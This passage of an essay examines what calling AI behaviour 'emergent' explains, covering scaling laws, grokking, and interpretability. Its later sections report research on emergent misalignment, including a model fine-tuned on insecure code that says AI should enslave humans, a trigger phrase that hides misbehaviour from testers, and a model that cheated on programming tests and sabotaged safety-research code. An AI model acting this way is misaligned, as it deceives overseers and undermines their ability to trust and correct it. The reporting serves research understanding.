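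A few weeks later, in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky turned to people who saw their ignorance as an advantage. He describes a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that people's ignorance of how a network works is a fact about those people, and can't be what makes the network work well. The man then said that intelligence is too hard to understand, so we need a way to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky replied that even if this succeeded, the builders would have no reason to expect a good result. He compared the approach to building a flying machine while knowing only that birds somehow fly.

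One reader later objected that people can build things they don't understand, and routinely do so in machine learning. Events since then have supported this objection, but they haven't resolved Yudkowsky's other worry, that builders who don't understand a system can't predict what it will do.

### From the wall back to the rules

Engineers can sometimes do what Hillis asked for, starting with the whole they want and working out rules for the parts. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014), by Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal, describes small climbing robots that build structures out of square bricks. As with termites, no robot directs the others. Each senses only nearby bricks and robots, and the robots coordinate entirely through the growing structure.

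A user gives the system a plan of the finished structure. Before building starts, a program turns the plan into one-way traffic directions and gives every robot the same ones. A robot carrying a brick finds the starting point, climbs on, follows the directions, and checks the heights of neighbouring stacks to decide whether it may put its brick down. Then it climbs off and fetches another.

The rules about heights are needed because the robots can't climb a step more than one brick high or push a brick into a gap between two others. A robot building without these rules could easily leave a cliff that no robot could climb or a gap that none could fill. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal proved that robots obeying the rules never get stuck in this way and always finish the planned structure. The bricks may go down in a different order each time, and adding robots changes the speed of the work but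 not the result. The team demonstrated the system with three real robots.

The wall is emergent in the broad sense, since no robot has a picture of it while building. But the engineers got the traffic directions from an exact plan, a list of what the robots could and couldn't do, and a proof, and the idea of emergence didn't help them with that.

Daniel Yamins and Nagpal asked which patterns local rules can make. Their *Automated Global-to-Local Programming in 1-D Spatial Multi-Agent Systems* (2008) deals with a line of simple agents, each of which sees only its near neighbours and chooses a state, such as black or white. The agents must reach the desired pattern from any starting arrangement and stay there. Yamins and Nagpal found that this is possible only if the pattern is locally checkable, meaning that agents who each look only at their own surroundings can together tell whether the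 whole pattern is right.

A repeating pattern of one black and two whites passes this test, even if agents see only one neighbour on each side. A black agent checks that both its neighbours are white, and a white agent checks that exactly one of its neighbours is black. If every check succeeds, the whole line must follow the pattern, though the ends need some care.

Making the left half of the line black and the right half white sounds just as easy, but it fails:

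```
right    B B B B W W W W
wrong    B B B B B W W W
```

Each agent sees itself and one neighbour on either side. In both lines the agents see the same few things: all black, all white, or the place where black meets white. So if the agents' rule makes them stop in the first line, they will also stop in the second. Letting them see further doesn't help when the line is long enough. Giving each one a fixed amount of memory doesn't help either, if the same rule has to work for lines of every length.

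Yamins and Nagpal also gave a general method for constructing a rule that produces any locally checkable pattern. A builder can therefore find out whether a goal is achievable before trying any rules, and if it isn't, can see that the agents need longer sight or more memory. This is real guidance about emergent behaviour, but it applies to a very simple world. It also requires an exact description of the goal, which an engineer can write for a wall or a row of colours but nobody can write for intelligence.

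### Keeping whatever passes the test

When builders can't describe the system they want, they may still be able to test whether they have it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this approach to make a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip whose connections a computer can change, and limited the circuit to 100 cells in one corner. A designer would normally include a clock to time the tones. Thompson left it out, although the cells switch in billionths of a second and even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat.

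Each of the 50 candidates was a string of 1,800 bits that set the chip's connections. A computer loaded each candidate onto the physical chip, played the tones, scored the output, and bred new candidates mainly from the high scorers, much as Mitchell's team did with its rules. After a few thousand generations, the best circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other.

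Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered by fixing their outputs one at a time. Fixing some cells made the circuit work less well even though they had no connected path to the output. They must have been affecting the others through a physical side effect that an ordinary circuit diagram leaves out. The circuit also worked only over a temperature range of about 10 degrees. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, it performed worse and needed another hundred generations of evolution to recover. Later analysis explained much, but not all, of how the circuit works.

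All the tests took place on one corner of one chip, so the computer couldn't measure whether the circuit would work on a warmer day or on another chip. In later experiments Thompson tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures, which made the resulting circuits much more reliable. He had learned what to test when building circuits, and he could apply that without knowing how they worked.

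In a 1988 essay, Hillis reported evolving programs that sort numbers, using populations of hundreds of thousands over tens of thousands of generations. He didn't understand in detail how the programs worked, and wrote that if they had failed he "would have had very little idea about how to fix it". Two years later he published a way to improve them by letting the test cases evolve as well. He rewarded test cases that the programs sorted incorrectly, so the programs kept facing harder problems. For lists of 16 numbers, his best result went from 65 comparisons to 61, while the best known design needed 60.

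### What guided deep learning

Thrun's programmers left a few gaps for the computer to fill. In deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, nearly the whole program is a gap. Besides the layout and the examples, engineers choose a loss, which is a number L that measures how badly the network is doing. Training then changes every parameter w by a small amount, over and over:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

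The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η sets the size of the step. Thompson had to try each random change to see whether it helped. The gradient shows which way to move every parameter at once, even with a trillion of them.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument for building this way. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looked back over 70 years of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build in what people know about the subject. This helped at first, but methods that used more computing power always overtook this approach. He argues that this happened because "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only methods that let a machine discover those contents for itself.

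Part of Sutton's advice is "not X" advice of the type Yvain defended, since it tells researchers to stop writing their own knowledge into their programs. But Sutton also named two methods to use instead, search and learning. A researcher could follow his advice without having any opinion about emergence.

The advice to use more computing power became much more exact in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. When neither data nor training time was holding a model back, its loss depended on the number of parameters N like this:

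L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a 16 per cent reduction. Similar laws held for the amount of data and computing power. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any additional computing power should go towards a bigger model.

That conclusion was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise with more careful training and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but was trained on over four times as much text, using about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Guidance for a builder should work like this, by giving a number that others can check and correct to make the next model better.

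The loss for a language model measures how well it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model that has read "I" gives "really" a probability of 1/2, then gives "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

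Raising e to this power gives 4, the perplexity. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A good predictor can also compress text, because a word with probability p needs only about log₂(1/p) bits.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the builders of modern AI are mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He calls this a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software with a different technique for each ability, which is what modern AI might look like from a distance. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured before any later training, and proposed that companies use this measure to agree on safety limits.

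Hillis described a seductive idea, that a big enough network would begin to think before anyone understood thinking. Hillis underestimated this idea, because people have since made networks much bigger, the networks have become much more capable, and their builders still can't say in detail how they work. But Hillis was discussing randomly connected neurons that start to think at some critical size, and size alone doesn't have that effect. A network with a trillion random parameters produces gibberish. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, its loss is at best about 11.5, the same as guessing. Training makes such a network capable by changing the strengths of its connections, while leaving their number and pattern the same.

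Most of the guidance therefore came from the objective, the gradient and measured trends. Data also mattered a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's published methods and public collections of text. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their tests used little computing by industry standards, so the ratio may differ for the largest models. Belief in emergence probably did help by keeping connectionists working on neural networks in years when other methods did better. That was a good bet, but they couldn't use the belief to decide how many layers a network should have.

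### What the trends leave out

Smooth curves can also mislead. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to losses that Pachocki had published and OpenAI had measured on a sample of its own code. They left out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent. Under a power law, the fall would slow down if computing power grew at a steady rate, because each further improvement takes more computing power than the last.

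A LessWrong member, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the explanation is mostly ordinary. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then solved the problem, so two years of research took effect at once. This fits the public record, and gw offers it as the default explanation, which any other would have to improve on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small, though he doubts that the bend in the curve is a measurement error. Whichever explanation is right, no one outside the company had learned from the scaling law that the bend was coming. A scaling law describes what happens when developers keep using the same training recipe, and OpenAI seems to have corrected its recipe here.

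A builder also wants to know what a model will be able to do, and the loss gives only a rough idea. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its engineers had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, but the loss did not give them a list of its abilities. When Pachocki published his chart, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on its scale.

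Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which followed the training stage that loss measures. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but that it does not reflect the second. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models hardly improved at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

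Builders now look for trends in that later training as well. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model so that scores would rise steadily, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, over many thousands of steps. A team can use a trend like this to judge whether another month of training is likely to be worth the cost, but not to find out what methods the model has learned for getting its scores.

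### Growing AI and understanding it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that engineers "grow" AI systems of this kind. The engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the parameters and can read every parameter, but they don't know what most of them do. In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons for thinking that there is something to understand about intelligence, even though this approach has succeeded.

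People who declare something beyond understanding have usually been wrong. As late as 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin thought that biologists were coming to accept a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. Hempel and Oppenheim made much the same reply to Alexander's natural piety. This record is a good reason to keep looking for an explanation, though the explanation may be too long for anyone to use.

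Yudkowsky and Soares's second reason for thinking that intelligence has principles is that it shows regularities. Bees can build hives but not dams. Humans, with more or less the same genes, went from chipping handaxes to inventing nuclear reactors. Evolution can't have prepared them for each task separately, so something general must be at work. This is persuasive, but the general thing might be a way of learning, while the knowledge it produces is as messy as Sutton believes. Sutton could then be right about the contents of minds even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that intelligence has principles.

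The third argument is that there must be a level of description between neurons and everyday talk about people's motives. Your mother can predict your behavior better than the best formal models of the brain, so your behavior must have a structure that someone can know without simulating every neuron. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke in the same words, which also suggests a stable process. However, your mother makes her predictions with a brain as complicated as yours. Her success is good evidence that people are predictable, but weaker evidence that anyone could write down how she does it.

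Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that researchers already understand parts of the subject. For example, information theory explains why "a witch did it" is not a simpler explanation of a strange noise at night than physics. Under the principle of minimum message length, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of the data encoded with its help. "A witch did it" is short, but it fits any noise equally well, so it doesn't shorten the encoding of the data. This principle is closely related to the compression that Pachocki describes, so builders of language models have been using a piece of theory about intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 and whose programmers could explain every part of it. But Deep Blue only played chess, so its example doesn't establish that a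 more general intelligence would be as easy to understand.

They are less confident about language models. The same behaviour might arise in a thousand different places in a network, from a different cause in each, and they concede that a complete and short description may not exist. They compare this with a burning log. People may never be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away, yet they have learned what fire is, how to start it and how to use it. A science of intelligence could reasonably hope for similar general knowledge. Such knowledge would help less with a particular AI system, because the people who deploy it may care very much about one rare thing it does, while people who light a fire seldom care where a particular ember goes.

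## What calling an AI system's behaviour emergent has explained

AI researchers call some abilities of language models emergent because small models lack them. They also use the word for misbehaviour that spreads far beyond the examples a model learned it from, and sometimes for grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. In all three cases the name came before the explanation, so we can compare what people learned from the name with what they found out later.

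### Abilities that small models lack

Most AI researchers now use the definition Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, that an ability is emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. The standard example is three-digit addition. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that accuracy was about 1 per cent for the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters, about 8 per cent for the one with about 13 billion, and about 80 per cent for the one with about 175 billion.

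The definition describes a pattern on a chart but doesn't explain how a model adds. Wei and colleagues admitted that there were "few compelling explanations" for why the abilities appeared as they did. The label does serve as a warning that extrapolations from small models will sometimes be wrong. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather. A model's average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on one, just as a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a single day's.

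This warning would have helped GPT-3's developers. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. The developers suspected it failed because it reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right, but it later beat chance once it had 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's failure was weak evidence against its design.

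No one can tell from the warning what size will be enough, and that size depends on the training. On a broad test of school and professional subjects, DeepMind's Gopher did well with 280 billion parameters, and its better-trained Chinchilla did well with 70 billion. An ability can therefore be emergent in one family of models but not in another. This fits Hempel and Oppenheim's view that something is emergent only relative to a choice of parts, facts and theory.

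### How the scoring can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. A sum usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵:

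| Digits right | Five-digit answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model's accuracy on each digit rises by 20 percentage points at each step, but its accuracy on whole answers rises by 14 points and then by 42.

Running the same arithmetic backwards on GPT-3's scores gives its per-digit accuracy. If every answer is treated as three digits long, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. Per-digit accuracy therefore rises by about 19 points for each doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points for each doubling after that, so improvement slows slightly where the original chart rises sharply. This calculation is rough because some answers have four digits and carrying makes some digits harder than others.

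The chart also has a large gap. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the second-largest model had 13 billion parameters and the largest was more than 13 times its size. With no models in between, nobody could tell whether the score jumped or rose steadily. At the other end of the chart, a short test can hide a small model's slight ability to add. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a test of 100 sums about nine times out of ten.

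Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models' answers to addition problems with a measure that gives partial credit, and the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. They then produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly. They could create the effect by changing only the measure, which is good evidence that the measure often causes it.

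Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that scoring only exact answers can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this finding did not explain why the scores jumped where they did.

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the new measures did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, which is a fair point, since a shop can't use a till that gets 70 per cent of the digits right. The jump in an all-or-nothing score is real for someone who wants to know when a model will become useful, whatever its cause, but the score is poor evidence of whether the model changed suddenly inside.

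Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The smooth curves are irrelevant to that claim. No single artificial neuron can add three-digit numbers, so addition is emergent in the broad sense, no matter how gradually the network learns it.

### What is left of the jumps

Some jumps remain under smoother measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, retested two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, this time recording the probability a model gave to the right answer. That probability hardly changed until the model's loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise. They therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of size. This definition accounts for Chinchilla,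 which reached a low loss with fewer parameters.

Other jumps have a simple cause in the network's design. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that no transformer can solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, and presents it as a strong counterexample to the idea that such jumps are a mirage. At least for that task, the jump is real. But once we know why the extra layer is needed, we can predict the jump from the number of layers, and calling it emergent explains nothing more.

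Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, survey further complications, including that when researchers train the same network repeatedly from different random starting values, some runs may learn the task while others fail. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and the rest score zero. If one run in ten succeeds at a certain size and five in ten succeed at a larger one, the average rises from 9 to 45 per cent. The average can climb smoothly even though hardly any network has an intermediate score. A team that trains only one very large model sees a single run's score rather than the average, so it may see a jump.

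A flat stretch in the average score can also be misleading. On some tests, models get worse at the hard questions for a while as they get better at the easy ones, so the average stays flat until they improve on both.

Berti and colleagues conclude that a sudden rise is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they look for a simple mechanism inside the network and ask whether changing it changes the ability. They say researchers have done this for only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds up when researchers change the measure, prompt and test questions and when they check the mechanism.

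In 2024, Sheng Lu and colleagues gave a more deflationary account, attributing the supposed emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This account would be progress because it replaces a long list of abilities with three, but in-context learning would still need to be explained.

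Forecasting has also improved. Shengding Hu and colleagues let small models attempt each task repeatedly until they succeeded, which made it possible to measure success rates so low that they would otherwise have appeared as zero. They then predicted the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, and reported an error of 0.05 per cent. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made them rise above chance at a smaller size than usual. They used these results to estimate where ordinary models would start to succeed, in some cases for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Both methods work only for tasks that somebody has already thought to test.

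None of this shows how a model adds. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer, and another found its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not learned one general method of addition either. So the "ability to add" that the charts show as a single line may be several partial methods that different models combine in different ways.

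### A network that learned to add on a dial

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on tables of arithmetic, holding back some of the entries as a test. In one case the network answered all its training examples correctly within a thousand steps, but it kept failing the test and reached nearly perfect scores only after about a million steps. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking.

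Calling it an emergent ability or a phase transition would only have described the curve again. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues instead analysed the internal workings of one such network. It had learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, as a clock does with 12. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

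They found that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on dials. On the simplest dial, adding 1 turns the pointer by one 113th of a circle. On a dial of frequency k, it turns the pointer by k of those steps. The network turned a and b into angles, combined them by the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles, and scored every possible answer c by roughly this formula:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

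If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every pointer is back at the top of its dial and every cosine equals 1. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 5, while 38 scores about −2. A single dial of frequency 1 would have given these answers nearly equal scores, 1 and 0.998, so the network needed more than one dial, and faster ones.

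Several tests supported this account. The formula reproduced about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's answers worse, and removing all other frequencies did no harm. An explanation invented after the fact could easily have failed these tests.

The account also explains why the improvement looks sudden even though the network changed gradually. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the dials, and how well it would do without them. In the first 1,400 rounds of training, it memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the dials, but the test score barely changed because the memorised answers were still interfering. Training also included weight decay, which constantly shrinks every parameter. Once the dials worked, the network no longer needed the memorised answers, so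 weight decay removed them and the test score rose sharply.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this into a theory that makes predictions. Memorising needs larger parameters with each extra example, while a general method needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay should therefore favour the general method when there are enough examples and memorising when there are too few. They predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a small enough set of examples. It did, and they named this "ungrokking". The theory meets Woodward's standard, and it predicted the effect of a change that nobody had tried.

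Later work corrected this picture. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that similar networks sometimes use a different method, which they called the pizza, in contrast to Nanda's clock. A pizza network averages the two pointers instead of multiplying to combine their angles. The average points in a useful direction, but it shrinks to nothing if the pointers are opposite each other, so the network gives its answer with less confidence for those pairs of numbers. A small change in a network's design or size can switch it from one method to the other. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both are versions of one more abstract method. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay, so weight decay, which cleared away the memorised answers in Nanda's network, isn't always necessary for grokking.

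These corrections were possible because Nanda and colleagues had made claims detailed enough to be wrong, unlike the bare statement that generalisation emerges.

### Bad code and bad character

The name "emergent misalignment" comes from a February 2025 paper of that title by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short extra round of training. The 6,000 examples were requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security hole the answer didn't mention. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored person might try. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, fixed in advance,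 the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

For comparison, other models were trained on secure code, and they behaved normally. So did models trained on the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on what the code implied about whoever was writing it. In another version, the code was insecure only when the request contained a certain phrase, and the resulting model was misaligned only when given that phrase. Someone testing this model without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

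Before publishing, the team showed AI researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers found the real ones very surprising. Calling the results "emergent" mostly expresses this surprise, and gives no reason to expect the class on computer security to make a difference.

Better explanations followed within months. As a network reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI analysed these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of "features". They looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. The most important one was active when the original model read quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a toxic persona feature. Turning it up in the original model produced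 misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned model reduced them.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found something similar in an open model without using a dictionary. They averaged the activations during misaligned answers, subtracted the average during normal ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction v. They could then remove that direction from any activation h:

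h ← h − (h · v)v

Removing a direction taken from a model trained on bad medical advice also greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on other harmful data. Different kinds of narrow training evidently pushed the model in much the same direction.

This doesn't explain why a model that could just learn to write bad code becomes bad in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalising it for any change outside the chosen subject. The general change fitted the training examples better for its size than the narrow one did, and it was more stable. Varma and colleagues had explained grokking similarly, arguing that training favours whichever solution needs smaller parameters. Language models are trained on a lot of text about villains, so a villain is probably easy for them to imitate, while a character who is careless with code but otherwise decent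 takes more work to specify.

This explanation has practical uses that the name alone does not. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere computed directions for traits such as malice and flattery, and measured how far each set of training examples lay along them. This let them predict which sets would shift a model's character before anyone had trained on them. They could also limit the shift by adding the unwanted direction to the activations during training, because the model then had to change less to fit the examples. Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to realign a misaligned model. In some of their mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic feature became more active before the model gave any misaligned answers to the usual test questions.

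In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the lesson of the computer security class. Their model had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned in other ways, even sabotaging code meant for safety research. When they added a line to the training instructions saying that such cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the other misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They also found that ordinary safety training could leave a model well behaved in conversation but still misaligned when it worked as an agent, so a model that answers Betley's questions well has not necessarily recovered.

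The explanation takes as given that the model contains a direction for bad characters. It does not show how the training text created that direction or how the direction leads to each answer. It does identify a cause, which is enough to choose a way to correct the behaviour.

### Whether to start from the neurons

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks that explanations of this kind miss what matters about emergence. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he rejects the usual definitions because they refer only to outward signs, such as a jump on a chart. If people had only ever built large models, nobody could define an emergent ability by its absence from small ones, yet the ability would still have causes. Havlík also rejects Lu's deflationary account. He argues that a network does nothing without an input, so examples in the prompt can't be a separate cause that explains the abilities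 in place of the network.

Havlík's own view is that one can't analytically derive a network's abilities from its neurons, or work back from the abilities to the neurons, even though each neuron does simple, well-understood arithmetic. Havlík compares this to Bedau's claim about cellular automata. To find out what a network will be able to do, one has to train it and see. On this view, emergent phenomena are "brute empirical facts", and a mechanistic explanation of grokking is "not a satisfactory goal". This comes close to Alexander's natural piety, although Havlík insists there is nothing mysterious about it.

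The network that learned modular addition is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its parameters the rule it uses to add pairs of numbers it had never seen. Havlík might answer that the explanation is about frequencies spread over many neurons, not individual neurons. That is true, but reductionist explanations have always been allowed to include how the parts are connected. A better answer would be that a one-layer network with a single task is a very easy case. Even so, the failure to explain a large model completely is evidence that explaining it is hard, not that it is impossible in principle.

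Havlík also relies on the finding that changing one starting parameter by a ten-billionth can alter the trained network as much as starting again from new random values. This rules out predicting each parameter of the finished network, but it may still be possible to predict what the network will be able to do, since networks that start from different random values often end up with much the same abilities. Nanda's networks, for instance, used different frequencies on different runs but still relied on dials.

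The comparison with Bedau also needs some care, because a trained network processes each input in a fixed number of steps. Running it is therefore quick, and there may be no need for a shortcut. But nobody can run it on every possible input, and a dangerous response may come up once in a billion inputs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is looking for a way round this. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a "hoped-for pipeline" in which researchers watch a network's structure form during training and use it to estimate how often the network will fail badly, even if no test has produced such a failure. If this worked for large models, people could derive an important fact about a network's behaviour without running it on the inputs in question. So far this is a research programme, and Winer presents it as one. The estimate would also be harder to make for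 an agent that works for days, because each action changes what it sees next.

Others agree that networks need explaining but doubt that researchers should start with the smallest parts. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't track individual molecules. They argue that AI models, like the weather, are complex systems, and that researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

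Their main argument is that a large model is too big to explain briefly. It takes up terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they say, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. They add that a summary drops the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. The argument is convincing for a whole model, but people usually want to explain one behaviour, such as why a model praised a tyrant, and that explanation may well be short. The point about unusual cases also counts against their own approach, since a pattern across many neurons is itself a summary.

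Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record. One method meant to show which parts of an image a network was using gave nearly the same pictures after researchers scrambled some of the network's layers. A neuron that seemed to have a clear role in one set of sentences responded to something quite different in another. A DeepMind team needed months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

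This record justifies suspicion of any single result. The verdict that the returns were "roughly nonexistent" has held up less well. A month after the essay appeared, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona feature. Soligo and Turner found a similar direction by subtraction, a method much closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so the two approaches gave much the same result on emergent misalignment.

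Newer evidence suggests that the small parts may be easier to understand than either side assumed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire examined neurons in an open model, Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent seemed to have one main function, and only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures, according to the summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports another Goodfire finding, that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. If these results hold for the largest models, researchers will have a much better list of parts, but they will still have to work out what the parts do together, which Havlík thinks is where the difficulty begins.

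### Settling for partial tools

Some of the people who had tried hardest to explain networks completely have since changed course, including Neel Nanda, who led the work on grokking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make AI safe.

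Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One practical reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Another is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less.

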